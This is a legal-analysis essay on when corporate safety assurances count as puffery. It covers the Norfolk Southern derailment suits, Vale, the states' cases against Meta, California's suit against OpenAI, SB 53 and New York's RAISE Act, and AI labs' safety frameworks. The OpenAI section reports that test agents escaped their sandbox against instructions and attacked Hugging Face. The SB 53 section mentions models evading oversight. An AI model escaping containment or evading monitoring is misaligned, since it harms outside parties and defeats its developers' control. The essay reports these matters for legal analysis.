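On February 3, 2023, a 149-car Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Claims Journal's *Norfolk Southern Wins Dismissal of Bondholder Lawsuit Over 2023 Ohio Derailment* (2025) puts the costs at $1.44 billion. Since 2019 the railroad had followed a strategy called Precision Scheduled Railroading, running longer, heavier trains with fewer workers. It cut its workforce by 30% and tied executives' bonuses to lower operating expenses, according to Legal Newsline's *Norfolk Southern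 bondholders one step closer to big ruling* (2024). One former employee said derailments then happened in the yard "every day or every week".

Pension funds that had bought the railroad's bonds sued in New York under Section 11. In July 2024, Magistrate Judge Sarah Cave recommended that the trial judge let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the railroad's assurances did not guarantee there would be no accidents, but she thought they "could still have misled investors" if the railroad was making its operations less safe at the time.

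The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, dismissed the whole suit in February 2025. Claims Journal reports that he found the company had no duty to disclose that the strategy had increased the risk of accidents, or that federal regulators had judged its conductor training inadequate in 2021. The funds appealed but abandoned most of their claims, according to WilmerHale (2026), the law firm that defended the railroad. They challenged only seven statements, and the Second Circuit rejected all seven challenges in *Ohio Carpenters Pension Fund v. Norfolk Southern Corp.* (2026), an unpublished order that sets no precedent.

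| What Norfolk Southern wrote | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|
| Its business model was "designed to assure" safe, efficient and reliable operations | Too general |
| "Safety is a way of life at Norfolk Southern" | Too general |
| "We remain committed to protecting our employees" | Too general |
| Safety is "part of who we are" and "core to our business strategy" | Too general |
| Its "I am Coming Home" safety message, which it displayed prominently in its yards and shops, illustrated its commitment to an injury-free workplace | The commitment was too general, and the funds did not allege that the company had failed to display the message |
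| It provided hands-on and simulation training "designed to improve training effectiveness and safety outcomes" | The funds did not allege that the training lacked either component, and the part about its purpose was puffery |
| Its board had set up a committee in 2020 to monitor compliance with its safety programs | The funds did not allege that the committee did not exist or did not do this work |

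The funds argued that the four general statements deserved closer scrutiny because the railroad was legally required to carry hazardous materials, which made its safety unusually important. The judges replied that this argument "conflates the importance of a statement with its materiality". The funds also pointed out that competing railroads made similar statements, but the judges treated this as further evidence that no investor would take such statements seriously. Following their court's decision in the SAIC case, the judges held that it did not matter whether the company was making its operations less safe at the time.

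The ruling on training is the most doubtful. A reader told that a railroad uses hands-on training and simulations to improve safety will probably assume that the training is adequate. The funds alleged that it was a six-week "cram course" that did not properly test what employees had learned. The judges answered that this "only confirms that a training program did exist". That answers the charge that the statement was false, but it doesn't rebut the charge that it was a half-truth, because a training program can exist and still be inadequate.

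The weakness may have been in the funds' complaint. The funds mentioned training only briefly and concentrated on staffing cuts, poor maintenance and overworked engineers, none of which contradicts a sentence about training. The ruling on the committee is easier to defend because the funds alleged nothing that would make the description misleading.

The judges divided the statement about "I am Coming Home" into a vague commitment and a true fact about where the company displayed that message. Neither part was grounds for liability by itself. But the company had offered the message as evidence of the commitment, and a regulator assessing the statement's net impression would read the two together.

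The funds also argued that Norfolk Southern should have disclosed more about its safety practices regardless of what it had written, but the judges found nothing that required it to. They quoted the 1993 *Time Warner* decision, under which a company need not disclose a fact merely because a reasonable investor "would very much like to know" it. Cave had quoted the same sentence but reached the opposite conclusion.

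### The shareholders' suit in Georgia

Norfolk Southern's shareholders sued the company in Atlanta, alleging securities fraud under Section 10(b), which required them to plead scienter. Their *Consolidated Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2024) challenges the company's assurances to Congress and its claim to be carrying out the new strategy "without sacrificing safety". According to *Norfolk Southern Corporation*, a case summary by the shareholders' law firm Kessler Topaz, they alleged that the company had meanwhile nearly doubled the length and weight of its trains, reduced training and delayed critical maintenance.

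The shareholders also sued over what Norfolk Southern said after the derailment. Three days after the accident, the company ordered the detonation of tank cars full of vinyl chloride, a flammable chemical, and said this was necessary to protect the public. The shareholders alleged that the company knew the cars posed no further risk of combustion and wanted to reopen the line quickly. Trains were running through East Palestine again the day after the detonation.

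On March 24, 2025, less than a month after Kaplan's ruling, Judge Steven Grimberg refused to dismiss any part of the suit. He hesitated to rule out claims over the safety statements because of the shareholders' "substantial allegations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Norfolk Must Battle Lawsuit After Ohio Derailment Stock Fall* (2025). A summary in Law360's *Bucks County Employees Retirement System et al. v. Norfolk Southern Corporation* says he found the statements specific enough to be material. Robbins Geller's *Investors' Suit Against Norfolk Southern Presses Ahead*, an announcement by another of the shareholders' law firms, quotes him on the "heightened importance of safety" to investors when a company works in "an industry fraught with danger".

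Grimberg also thought the inference that executives knew the truth was "not only strong, but overwhelming". His reasons, which Kessler Topaz quotes, were that the shareholders had alleged that putting profit and efficiency ahead of safety was part of the company's business model, that top executives had imposed it through railroad-wide policies, and that it was "discoverable by anyone who cared to look". He presumably meant anyone inside the company, since if investors could have discovered it too, Norfolk Southern could argue that it had not deceived them.

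Grimberg gave particular weight to an admission by Alan Shaw, the former chief executive, that the company's "near-term focus" had been "solely on profits". The admission is less damning than it sounds, because "near-term" suggests that Shaw may have been contrasting quick profits with long-term growth, not with safety. The law firms that won the ruling chose which passages to quote, so the quotations probably show the parts of Grimberg's reasoning most favorable to shareholders.

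On February 27, 2026, the day the Second Circuit ruled against the bondholders, the shareholders asked Grimberg to certify a class. Norfolk Southern opposed the request in April, arguing that the lead plaintiffs could not adequately represent people who had bought stock after the derailment (Kim, 2026, *Norfolk Slams Investors' Cert. Bid In Rail Safety Claims Suit*). The two sides were due to finish their written arguments on May 29 while continuing to gather evidence.

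### Why the results differed

The bondholders lost even though they sued under the easier statute, Section 11, which does not require scienter. But Section 11 limited them to the company's offering documents, which lawyers usually draft with care. The shareholders could also use what executives had told Congress and the public.

That gave the shareholders better statements to challenge. "Without sacrificing safety" refers to a particular strategy and implies a comparison of the railroad's safety before and after it, which a court could examine using records of staffing, inspections and accidents. The phrase could well be a half-truth too, since it assures investors that the strategy does not reduce safety but leaves out the cuts. None of the seven statements in the bondholders' appeal made such a claim. According to Robbins Geller, Grimberg observed that the shareholders appeared to have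 made arguments that the New York plaintiffs had not.

The two judges also had to follow different appeals courts. The Second Circuit's decisions in the JPMorgan and SAIC cases made it hard for Kaplan to find general statements material. Under the Eleventh Circuit's *Carvelli*, which bound Grimberg, vagueness is a strong but not conclusive sign of immateriality. That gave him more freedom to consider context, though *Carvelli* also held that a speaker's bad faith is irrelevant to whether a statement is puffery.

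These differences don't explain all of the disagreement, because Cave and Kaplan disagreed about the same complaint under the same statute and precedents. The disagreement seems to be about what has to be material. Kaplan and the Second Circuit considered how much weight an investor would give the company's words. Cave focused more on the serious safety problems that those words left out. The Supreme Court's usual test, whether the truth would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information, fits her approach better, but investors must still show that the company's words were misleading.

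If Norfolk Southern secretly weakened its safety systems, that helps prove that "without sacrificing safety" was false, but it does not make "safety is a way of life" any more informative to an investor who didn't know about the change. Grimberg's reasoning is therefore stronger if he relied on the more specific statements the shareholders cited than if he treated their "substantial allegations" as a reason to find every general assurance material.

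Differences between the statements probably account for most of the split. A shareholder who sued in New York over "without sacrificing safety" would have had a reasonable chance of avoiding a puffery ruling, though scienter would still have been an obstacle.

### Vale's two dams

Judges in New York have sometimes allowed claims over general statements because of their context, despite the Second Circuit's precedents. In 2015 the Fundão dam collapsed at a Brazilian mine that the mining company Vale co-owned. Investors sued in New York over Vale's statements about its risk-mitigation plans, policies and procedures, among other things. In March 2017 the court let most of the case proceed, according to *In re Vale S.A. Securities Litigation* by BLB&G, the investors' lawyers.

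After the Fundão collapse, Vale publicly committed to minimizing environmental damage. On January 25, 2019, another of its dams collapsed at Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Vale's stock fell more than 8% that day. On January 28, Reuters reported that the company would face criminal prosecution, the stock fell 18%, and shareholders sued.

In May 2020, the federal trial court in Brooklyn rejected Vale's argument that its statements about safety and sustainability were too generic to support the suit. K&L Gates' *Vale's ESG Disclosures Lead to Regulatory and Shareholder Litigation* (2022) quotes the court's reasoning that Vale had "repeatedly emphasized its commitment" to these priorities and so had "put the topic at issue". The court therefore could not rule as a matter of law that investors would find the statements immaterial. One of them, that "sustainability is part of the core business",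 is hardly more specific than Norfolk Southern's "core to our business strategy".

Repetition alone is a weak reason for the ruling, because repeating a vague sentence does not make it more precise, and companies often copy such sentences from one annual report to the next. At most, repetition suggests that the company expected the words to persuade somebody.

The earlier disaster is a better reason to treat the assurances as meaningful. After the first dam collapsed, investors would obviously want to know whether the others were safe. A general assurance can be informative when it answers a particular question, just as "I'm fine" means more from someone who has just fallen downstairs than from someone exchanging greetings.

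When the SEC sued Vale in 2022, it alleged that the company had also told investors that all its dams were certified as stable, a statement that anyone with its audit records could check. According to the SEC, Vale had knowingly or recklessly obtained eight fraudulent stability declarations for the Brumadinho dam and had removed auditors who refused to cooperate. K&L Gates reports that the SEC also alleged that the dam did not meet Vale's own safety standards. An investor who had read about the certificates had more reason to take Vale's general commitments seriously, and would have had a strong legal claim even without those commitments.

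Kaplan Fox's *Vale S.A.*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, reports that Judge Eric Komitee refused to break up the class in March 2026 and that the parties were still waiting for the court to schedule summary judgment motions and a trial. No court has therefore decided whether Vale's general statements actually mattered to investors.

The same Brooklyn court has given less weight to a company's praise of its internal controls. A&O Shearman's *Eastern District of New York Narrows Opt Out Securities Suit* describes a case in which investors sued an iron ore mining company separately from a class action. The court held that the company's broad claims about the effectiveness of its disclosure controls were puffery because they did not specify which procedures were effective or how they worked.

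### Reassurance after an accident

Not everything a company says after an accident is actionable. In a suit filed in 2020 against the coal company Peabody Energy, investors challenged statements about its safety practices, a fire at one of its mines and its ability to reopen that mine. In March 2022 Judge Castel allowed only the claims about the fire to proceed, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action*. Norfolk Southern's explanation for detonating the tank cars resembles the statements about the fire, because it concerned a known event and particular equipment.

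Accidents also give people a reason to doubt a company's general reassurances. Judge Shah thought investors would discount Boeing's claims about the 737 MAX because everyone knew that one had just crashed. Both views can be right, because after an accident investors want reassurance more but also know that the company badly wants to give it. An answer to the question the accident raised, such as whether the other dams have the same defect, is more useful to them than a general assurance.

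### When safety is central to the business

Grimberg's remark about an "industry fraught with danger" reflects a common argument for treating general safety language as actionable. A railroad that carries poisonous chemicals may not prosper if it is careless about workplace safety, whereas a software company can. The Massey court relied partly on a similar connection between safety and a coal company's success.

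The Second Circuit's reply, that a statement isn't material just because its subject is important, is correct but incomplete. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that a railroad's cost-cutting has made it dangerous. If every railroad, dangerous or not, says "safety is core to our business", the investor should still think the chance is 30% after reading that sentence, whether an accident would cost the company a million dollars or a billion.

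But the reply works only if the sentence conveys no information. Suppose instead that every safe railroad says it has cut costs "without sacrificing safety", but only 60% of dangerous ones do, because the rest are afraid of being caught. Out of 100 railroads, 70 of them safe and 30 dangerous, all 70 safe ones and 18 dangerous ones would make the claim. An investor who hears it should lower the estimated risk that the railroad is dangerous from 30% to about 20%, since 18 of the 88 railroads making the claim are dangerous.

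If an accident would cost $1 million, a change of about 9.5 percentage points in its probability changes expected losses by about $95,000, which no investor in a large railroad would notice. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the same change is worth about $95 million. A statement's materiality therefore depends on how informative it is and how much an accident would cost, so judges have reason to be more cautious about dismissing a mildly informative statement when an accident could be ruinous.

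The 60% estimate in this example depends on the law, as did the effect of the cheerful talk in *Eisenstadt v. Centel*. If courts treat the claim as puffery, every dangerous railroad may start making it, and the investor's estimate will then stay at 30%.

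## State enforcement and the new AI safety statutes

Norfolk Southern's investors had to show that its assurances would have mattered to people buying its bonds or stock. A state attorney general suing over the same words would usually have less to prove. Under many consumer protection laws, the state can win without showing that anyone relied on a statement or lost money because of it, or that the company meant to deceive. Companies can still argue puffery, since a claim that nobody takes seriously is unlikely to mislead anyone. But that argument has not stopped states' cases against Meta from reaching trial or coming close to it. California and New York have now passed statutes that make the argument harder for AI developers to use.

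### One statute, two kinds of plaintiff

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state and private plaintiffs can both sue under it, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2009 the California Supreme Court held that a person who leads a class action over a misleading statement must also have relied on it. The attorney general doesn't have to meet either requirement and can seek civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot. In a complaint against Hyundai, the California Attorney General called those penalties mandatory for each act of unfair competition.

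A state doesn't have to prove reliance, which weakens the puffery defense but doesn't eliminate it. A company can still argue that consumers in general would ignore "safety comes first". But it can't win by showing that hardly anyone saw the statement, an argument that helped Uber defeat the taxi drivers. A small readership would at most reduce the number of violations.

In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as private plaintiffs under the California law, asking only for an injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the companies' warnings rather than their reassurances. It cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and the groups add that the companies are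 "not wrong". A puffery defense does not answer this argument, because the groups want the court to accept the warnings as true. Frank warnings make a developer harder to sue for deception, but they also give its critics evidence that it knew of the danger.

### Meta's assurances about children

In 2023, 33 states sued Meta together and Florida sued separately, alleging that Meta knew Facebook and Instagram harmed young users and told the public otherwise. The *Order Largely Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (2024), by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let most of the claims go ahead. She held that Meta's alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" about the risks to minors fitted readily within the states' consumer protection laws. Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from many claims, blocked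 most of the states' challenges to the design of the apps, which made the claims about Meta's own statements more important to their case.

Some of those statements were as vague as anything in the JPMorgan case. Instagram's website described the app as a "safe and supportive community", and Meta responded to a critical television report by saying "Protecting our community is more important than maximizing our profits". An investor suing in New York over either statement would probably have lost. But Gonzalez Rogers said she was "unwilling to parse and isolate every alleged misrepresentation", because each had to be read as part of an alleged scheme. The Second Circuit, by contrast, read Norfolk Southern's "I am Coming Home" message on its own.

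Parents seldom form an impression of an app from one sentence, so her approach is closer to how they actually judge one. Its drawback is that a slogan nobody could disprove may reach a jury because the company also said something false elsewhere.

Meta tried again after both sides had gathered their evidence, moving for summary judgment on seven grounds, the last of which was that some of its statements were puffery or aspirational. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then 29 states were suing over more than a hundred statements, and she held that one triable misrepresentation was enough for all the deception claims to proceed. Meta therefore could not avoid a trial by showing that most of the statements were puffery.

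The statements the judge discussed were mostly denials. Meta had told the BBC in 2018 that "at no stage" did wanting something to be addictive factor into its design process. In 2021 its head of safety told Congress, "I disagree with calling our products addictive." An internal study of teenagers' well-being found that "addiction is common on IG" (Instagram). Meta argued that the statements could not be false because the standard manuals of mental disorders do not list social media addiction. The judge answered that Meta had denied in general terms that its platforms were addictive, without mentioning a diagnosis, so a jury could give the word its ordinary meaning. The lack of precision hurt Meta here, since a narrower denial would have been easier to defend.

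The judge declined to make findings about particular statements because neither side had given her a list of those at issue, so the order does not establish that "safe and supportive community" is actionable. She had already refused to hear argument in April because the list was missing, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta summary judgment motions halted over missing statements* (2026). The ruling shows how hard it is to end a state's case with a puffery defense when the state is challenging a whole campaign.

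On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to halt the trial, which was due to start that week, according to the California Attorney General (2026). ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports that Meta has since settled with the states.

### Two verdicts in New Mexico

In March 2026, in a suit New Mexico brought on its own, a jury found that Meta had exposed children to predators and misled consumers about the risks. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury imposed $375 million in penalties and that a judge added $567 million in August.

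The second case concerned privacy and content moderation. In September a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had willfully violated the state's Unfair Practices Act about 43.9 million times. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jurors considered public statements in five categories, including users' control of their data, hate speech and the company's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions.

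At least some of the statements were easy to check. Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2010, "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone." After the scandal, the company promised to audit suspicious apps and notify everyone whose data those apps had misused. Judge Francis Mathew found that it had notified users of only two apps out of thousands. The Cambridge Analytica category accounted for more than 18 million of the violations. The verdict is therefore better evidence that breaking specific promises is legally risky than that making vague ones is.

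In October Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, about $570 per violation when the maximum was $5,000. He relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, and found that the company kept making promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. That evidence helped justify the size of the penalty, whereas in a securities case it would have been used to show scienter.

Meta's lawyer objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. Most private plaintiffs would struggle to overcome that objection, but it did not prevent this judgment. Meta may have more success on appeal using it to argue that the fine is excessive. ABC News reports that Meta's chief legal officer called the suit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and said the company expected to prevail.

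### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16. OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test environment, according to KQED.

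Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. The nuisance claim alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Puffery is no defense to this claim because it does not depend on anything the company said.

The deception claim does depend on what OpenAI said. In the introduction to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta paraphrases the company's assurances instead of quoting them. The table lists them from vaguest to most specific. No court has yet tested the allegations in the middle column.

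| OpenAI's assurance, in Bonta's paraphrase | What Bonta alleges | How specific the assurance is |
|---|---|---|
| It had robust monitoring of its models | It ignored or missed signs, for weeks, that agents had escaped | "Robust" is vague, though the existence of monitoring is checkable |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed protections during training and experiments | "Appropriate" is vague, but "throughout" is an embedded fact |
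| It ran tests under strict control and with constant oversight | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | "Constant" leaves no room for gaps |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage | Agents reached the internet and attacked another company | It promises a result, which an escape contradicts |

These ratings could change once the parties argue over the original sentences, because a paraphrase can turn a hedged statement into a firm one. If OpenAI wrote that it tests models in environments "designed to" contain them, one escape would not prove the sentence false. Bonta would then need to show that the company knew the design was inadequate, or at least that a reader would have assumed it had checked. He alleges something close to this, that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its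 models. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which could matter more than the escape. BP and SolarWinds faced similar allegations that they didn't follow procedures they had described publicly.

The case also involves a disclosure that resembles a half-truth. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap is most damaging if the company presented the 27 as a complete account. If it presented them as examples, the state's argument is weaker, although consumers might still have taken them to be most of the total.

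OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "we take misalignment seriously" (misalignment is behavior that departs from what a developer intended). Almost any court would treat that assurance as puffery. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller reply that is easier to test, in which OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps may persuade a judge that the company needs less supervision, but they do not show whether its earlier assurances were true.

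An attorney general can demand documents before suing, but that power seems to have helped Bonta less than it might have. He served a subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later. He alleges that OpenAI had produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, he will have to prove much of what OpenAI knew with evidence he has yet to obtain. But he does not face the automatic halt to discovery that stops investors from obtaining such evidence.

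The state wants an injunction, restitution, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. A thousand violations by both would cost $5 million, and a million would cost $5 billion. As in New Mexico, the total penalty could depend more on how violations are counted than on the rate. Boone reports that OpenAI was already facing suits from at least eight states over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to users. Florida's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's deceptive practices act and names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

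### What SB 53 requires

Bonta's complaint cites two old, general laws in its caption, but California also has a statute written for companies like OpenAI. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

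A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. In it, the developer has to describe how it approaches a list of subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its use of outside assessors
- the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight

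*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or escaping its developer's control.

The statute separately forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement "made in good faith" that was reasonable under the circumstances.

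Penalties for large developers under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can recover them. A private plaintiff might try to use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice in an Unfair Competition Law suit, but would still have to show a loss of money or property. The developer would also argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the state.

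These limits help explain why a prosecutor might prefer the older law. A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while penalties under a consumer protection law can grow with the number of people a statement reached. SB 53 also defines a reportable safety incident narrowly. The definition mostly requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has alleged that the attack on Hugging Face caused any of these. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test meant to elicit such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

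### New York's version and what the records are for

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it is close to SB 53. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) summarize the RAISE Act in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, a guide for companies by lawyers at Cooley.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
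| Safety framework | Publish it and comply with it; review it yearly | Adopt and publish it; review it yearly |
| Material changes | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Publish with reasons within 30 days |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Confidential summaries of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
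| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Pao and his co-authors are most concerned about litigation, where they expect plaintiffs to compare these records with what a company has told investors and customers. In their example, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It also had to tell regulators what had actually happened. The Michigan court compared the two accounts and found the difference sufficient to plead both falsity and scienter.

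A Connecticut statute could help plaintiffs even more with scienter. It requires large developers to send their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. Boeing's investors lost many of their claims because they had no document showing that its chief executive knew the company's safety reforms existed "in name only". If employees at an AI developer had reported a similar problem, the quarterly summary sent to its executives would have been such a document.

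The Cooley lawyers still advise that general statements about safety "are often treated as puffery", and recommend watching for words like "all", "every" and "fully" in public statements. This advice is sound for a company, but it also reflects the incentive to be vague that critics of the doctrine complain about. The statutes counteract this incentive by requiring developers to produce specific records regardless of what they say elsewhere.

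### Which puffery arguments survive

The state does not have to prove under SB 53 that anyone relied on a company's statement, so a lack of reliance is not a defense. The federal safe harbor for forecasts does not apply either.

A developer can still argue that a statement was immaterial, because the ban covers only statements that are *materially* false or misleading. The legislature did not specify to whom a statement must be material. In securities law, it must be material to an investor, who might not care whether a test took place if the share price is safe. A court reading SB 53 might instead consider what would matter to the public or to the officials who receive the reports, who would probably care about the test. But they would learn no more from "safety is central to our mission" than an investor would, so that statement would probably remain puffery.

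Good faith protects a developer more under SB 53 than under most consumer protection laws, but less than in a fraud case. A developer that sincerely but carelessly claims to have followed its framework would have a good defense to securities fraud, unless its carelessness amounted to recklessness. It would have no defense under SB 53, which requires the statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith. If the developer checked properly and was still wrong, SB 53 excuses the statement, but the Unfair Competition Law might not.

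SB 53 may also give companies a new argument against investors. The Ninth Circuit noted that Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics was practically compulsory, and that point fits safety frameworks better now that California requires them. Investors can reply that California also requires companies to follow their frameworks, and that a reader is entitled to assume a company is obeying the law. This is a good reply, but the Second Circuit's ruling for Cigna shows that some judges give little weight to general statements about following regulations.

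Unlike the rules discussed above, the duty to comply with the framework does not concern deception. If a developer writes "we will test every model before release" and then skips a test, the state can seek a penalty even if nobody read the sentence. The good-faith exception doesn't apply, because it covers only statements. The duty also covers plans that a company quietly drops, which courts have treated inconsistently under securities law. A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

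### Challenges from Washington and from developers

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In an executive order that December, President Donald Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. The threat to SB 53 comes from lawsuits and Congress, because a president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. If Congress overrode only statutes aimed at AI, states could probably keep suing developers for deception under their general consumer protection laws, as California is doing.

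Developers can also challenge disclosure laws themselves. xAI asked a federal court in California to block another of the state's statutes, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. Pao and colleagues report that in March 2026 the judge refused to block it while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. xAI has appealed. The ruling does not settle whether that statute is valid, and it did not concern SB 53.

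### A duty to follow a vague framework

SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a loosely worded framework creates a weak duty. If a framework commits the developer to apply "safeguards we consider sufficient", the developer violates it by failing to consider whether its safeguards are sufficient, but not by judging this poorly. If the framework says "we aim to involve outside experts", the developer can comply by having that aim, even if it never involves any. Hedged wording can also protect companies against deception claims, but there it works by making a statement hard to disprove rather than by making a duty easy to fulfill.

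In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said that the model had reached the "high" threshold and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the group had misread its framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it.

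A developer that defends itself this way relies on ambiguity in a document it wrote. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and there is a good case for doing the same here, because only the developer could have made the wording clearer. But courts also hesitate to penalize someone for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. SB 53 has no rule for choosing between these approaches. If judges take the second, an unclear framework will expose a developer to less liability than a clear one.

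The statute requires a developer to describe its thresholds, safeguards and incident response in its framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. A general statement that the developer takes catastrophic risk seriously would not describe a threshold. But the statute does not require the developer's approach to be strict or to be stated in terms an outsider could check. A developer could meet the requirement with a threshold that leaves the final decision to its own executives, as long as the framework explained this.

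## How the wording of AI safety frameworks would fare

California lets developers decide how strict their frameworks are, so much depends on the exact wording. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's is a good one to compare with the case law because it is detailed, includes a log of its changes, and scored highest in a study of twelve frameworks that included those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

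The wording in the table comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. The last column gives the predicted outcome if investors sued for securities fraud over each statement alone.

| Kind of statement | Anthropic's words | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "Mitigating the risks from our models is a top priority for us" | Puffery, like BP's "Safety is our number one priority" |
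| Aim | "we aim to make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs" | Puffery, because the policy gives no way to measure either side |
| Superlative | "We broadly expect to lead the industry" in practices that reduce AI risks | Fails unless Anthropic did not expect this |
| Opinion about the future | "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" for preventing some kinds of misuse | Fails unless Anthropic already knew it was falling short |
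| Conditional promise | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" if Anthropic is clearly ahead | Very hard to attack, because Anthropic decides whether the condition holds |
| Firm promise | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Easy to check, but a later breach would not make it false |
| Current practice | Its protections "include classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Actionable if untrue and material |

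The superlative is a weaker basis for liability than Uber's "industry-leading," which described background checks that Uber already ran. Anthropic only expects to lead, and adds that it can't guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. The safe harbor would not cover this forecast, because Anthropic was still a private company in July. But the investors would have to show that Anthropic didn't hold the expectation or had no basis for it.

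The statement about classifiers, by contrast, contains an embedded fact of the kind Judge Tigar found in Uber's "already best in class". Classifier guards are programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous material, such as help with weapons. Anthropic mentions them in a sentence that begins "We will maintain or improve on", which sounds like a promise about the future, but the sentence also describes what the protections already include. An expert could run the same attacks against the old and new classifiers and compare the results.

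### A promise with conditions

Anthropic promises to delay its work if it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic's example is a field that normally advances ninefold in a year but instead advances 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one. The delay lasts only as long as necessary and ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

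The threshold contains numbers, but nearly every step depends on what Anthropic concludes or believes. So an outsider who thinks the company should have paused can't show that it broke its promise. An investor would need something like a memo showing that the company's leaders agreed the conditions applied and decided to continue anyway.

A company can make a conditional safety promise easier to enforce by announcing that the condition has been met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its shares began trading. After such an announcement, a company can hardly argue that the duties it activated never applied.

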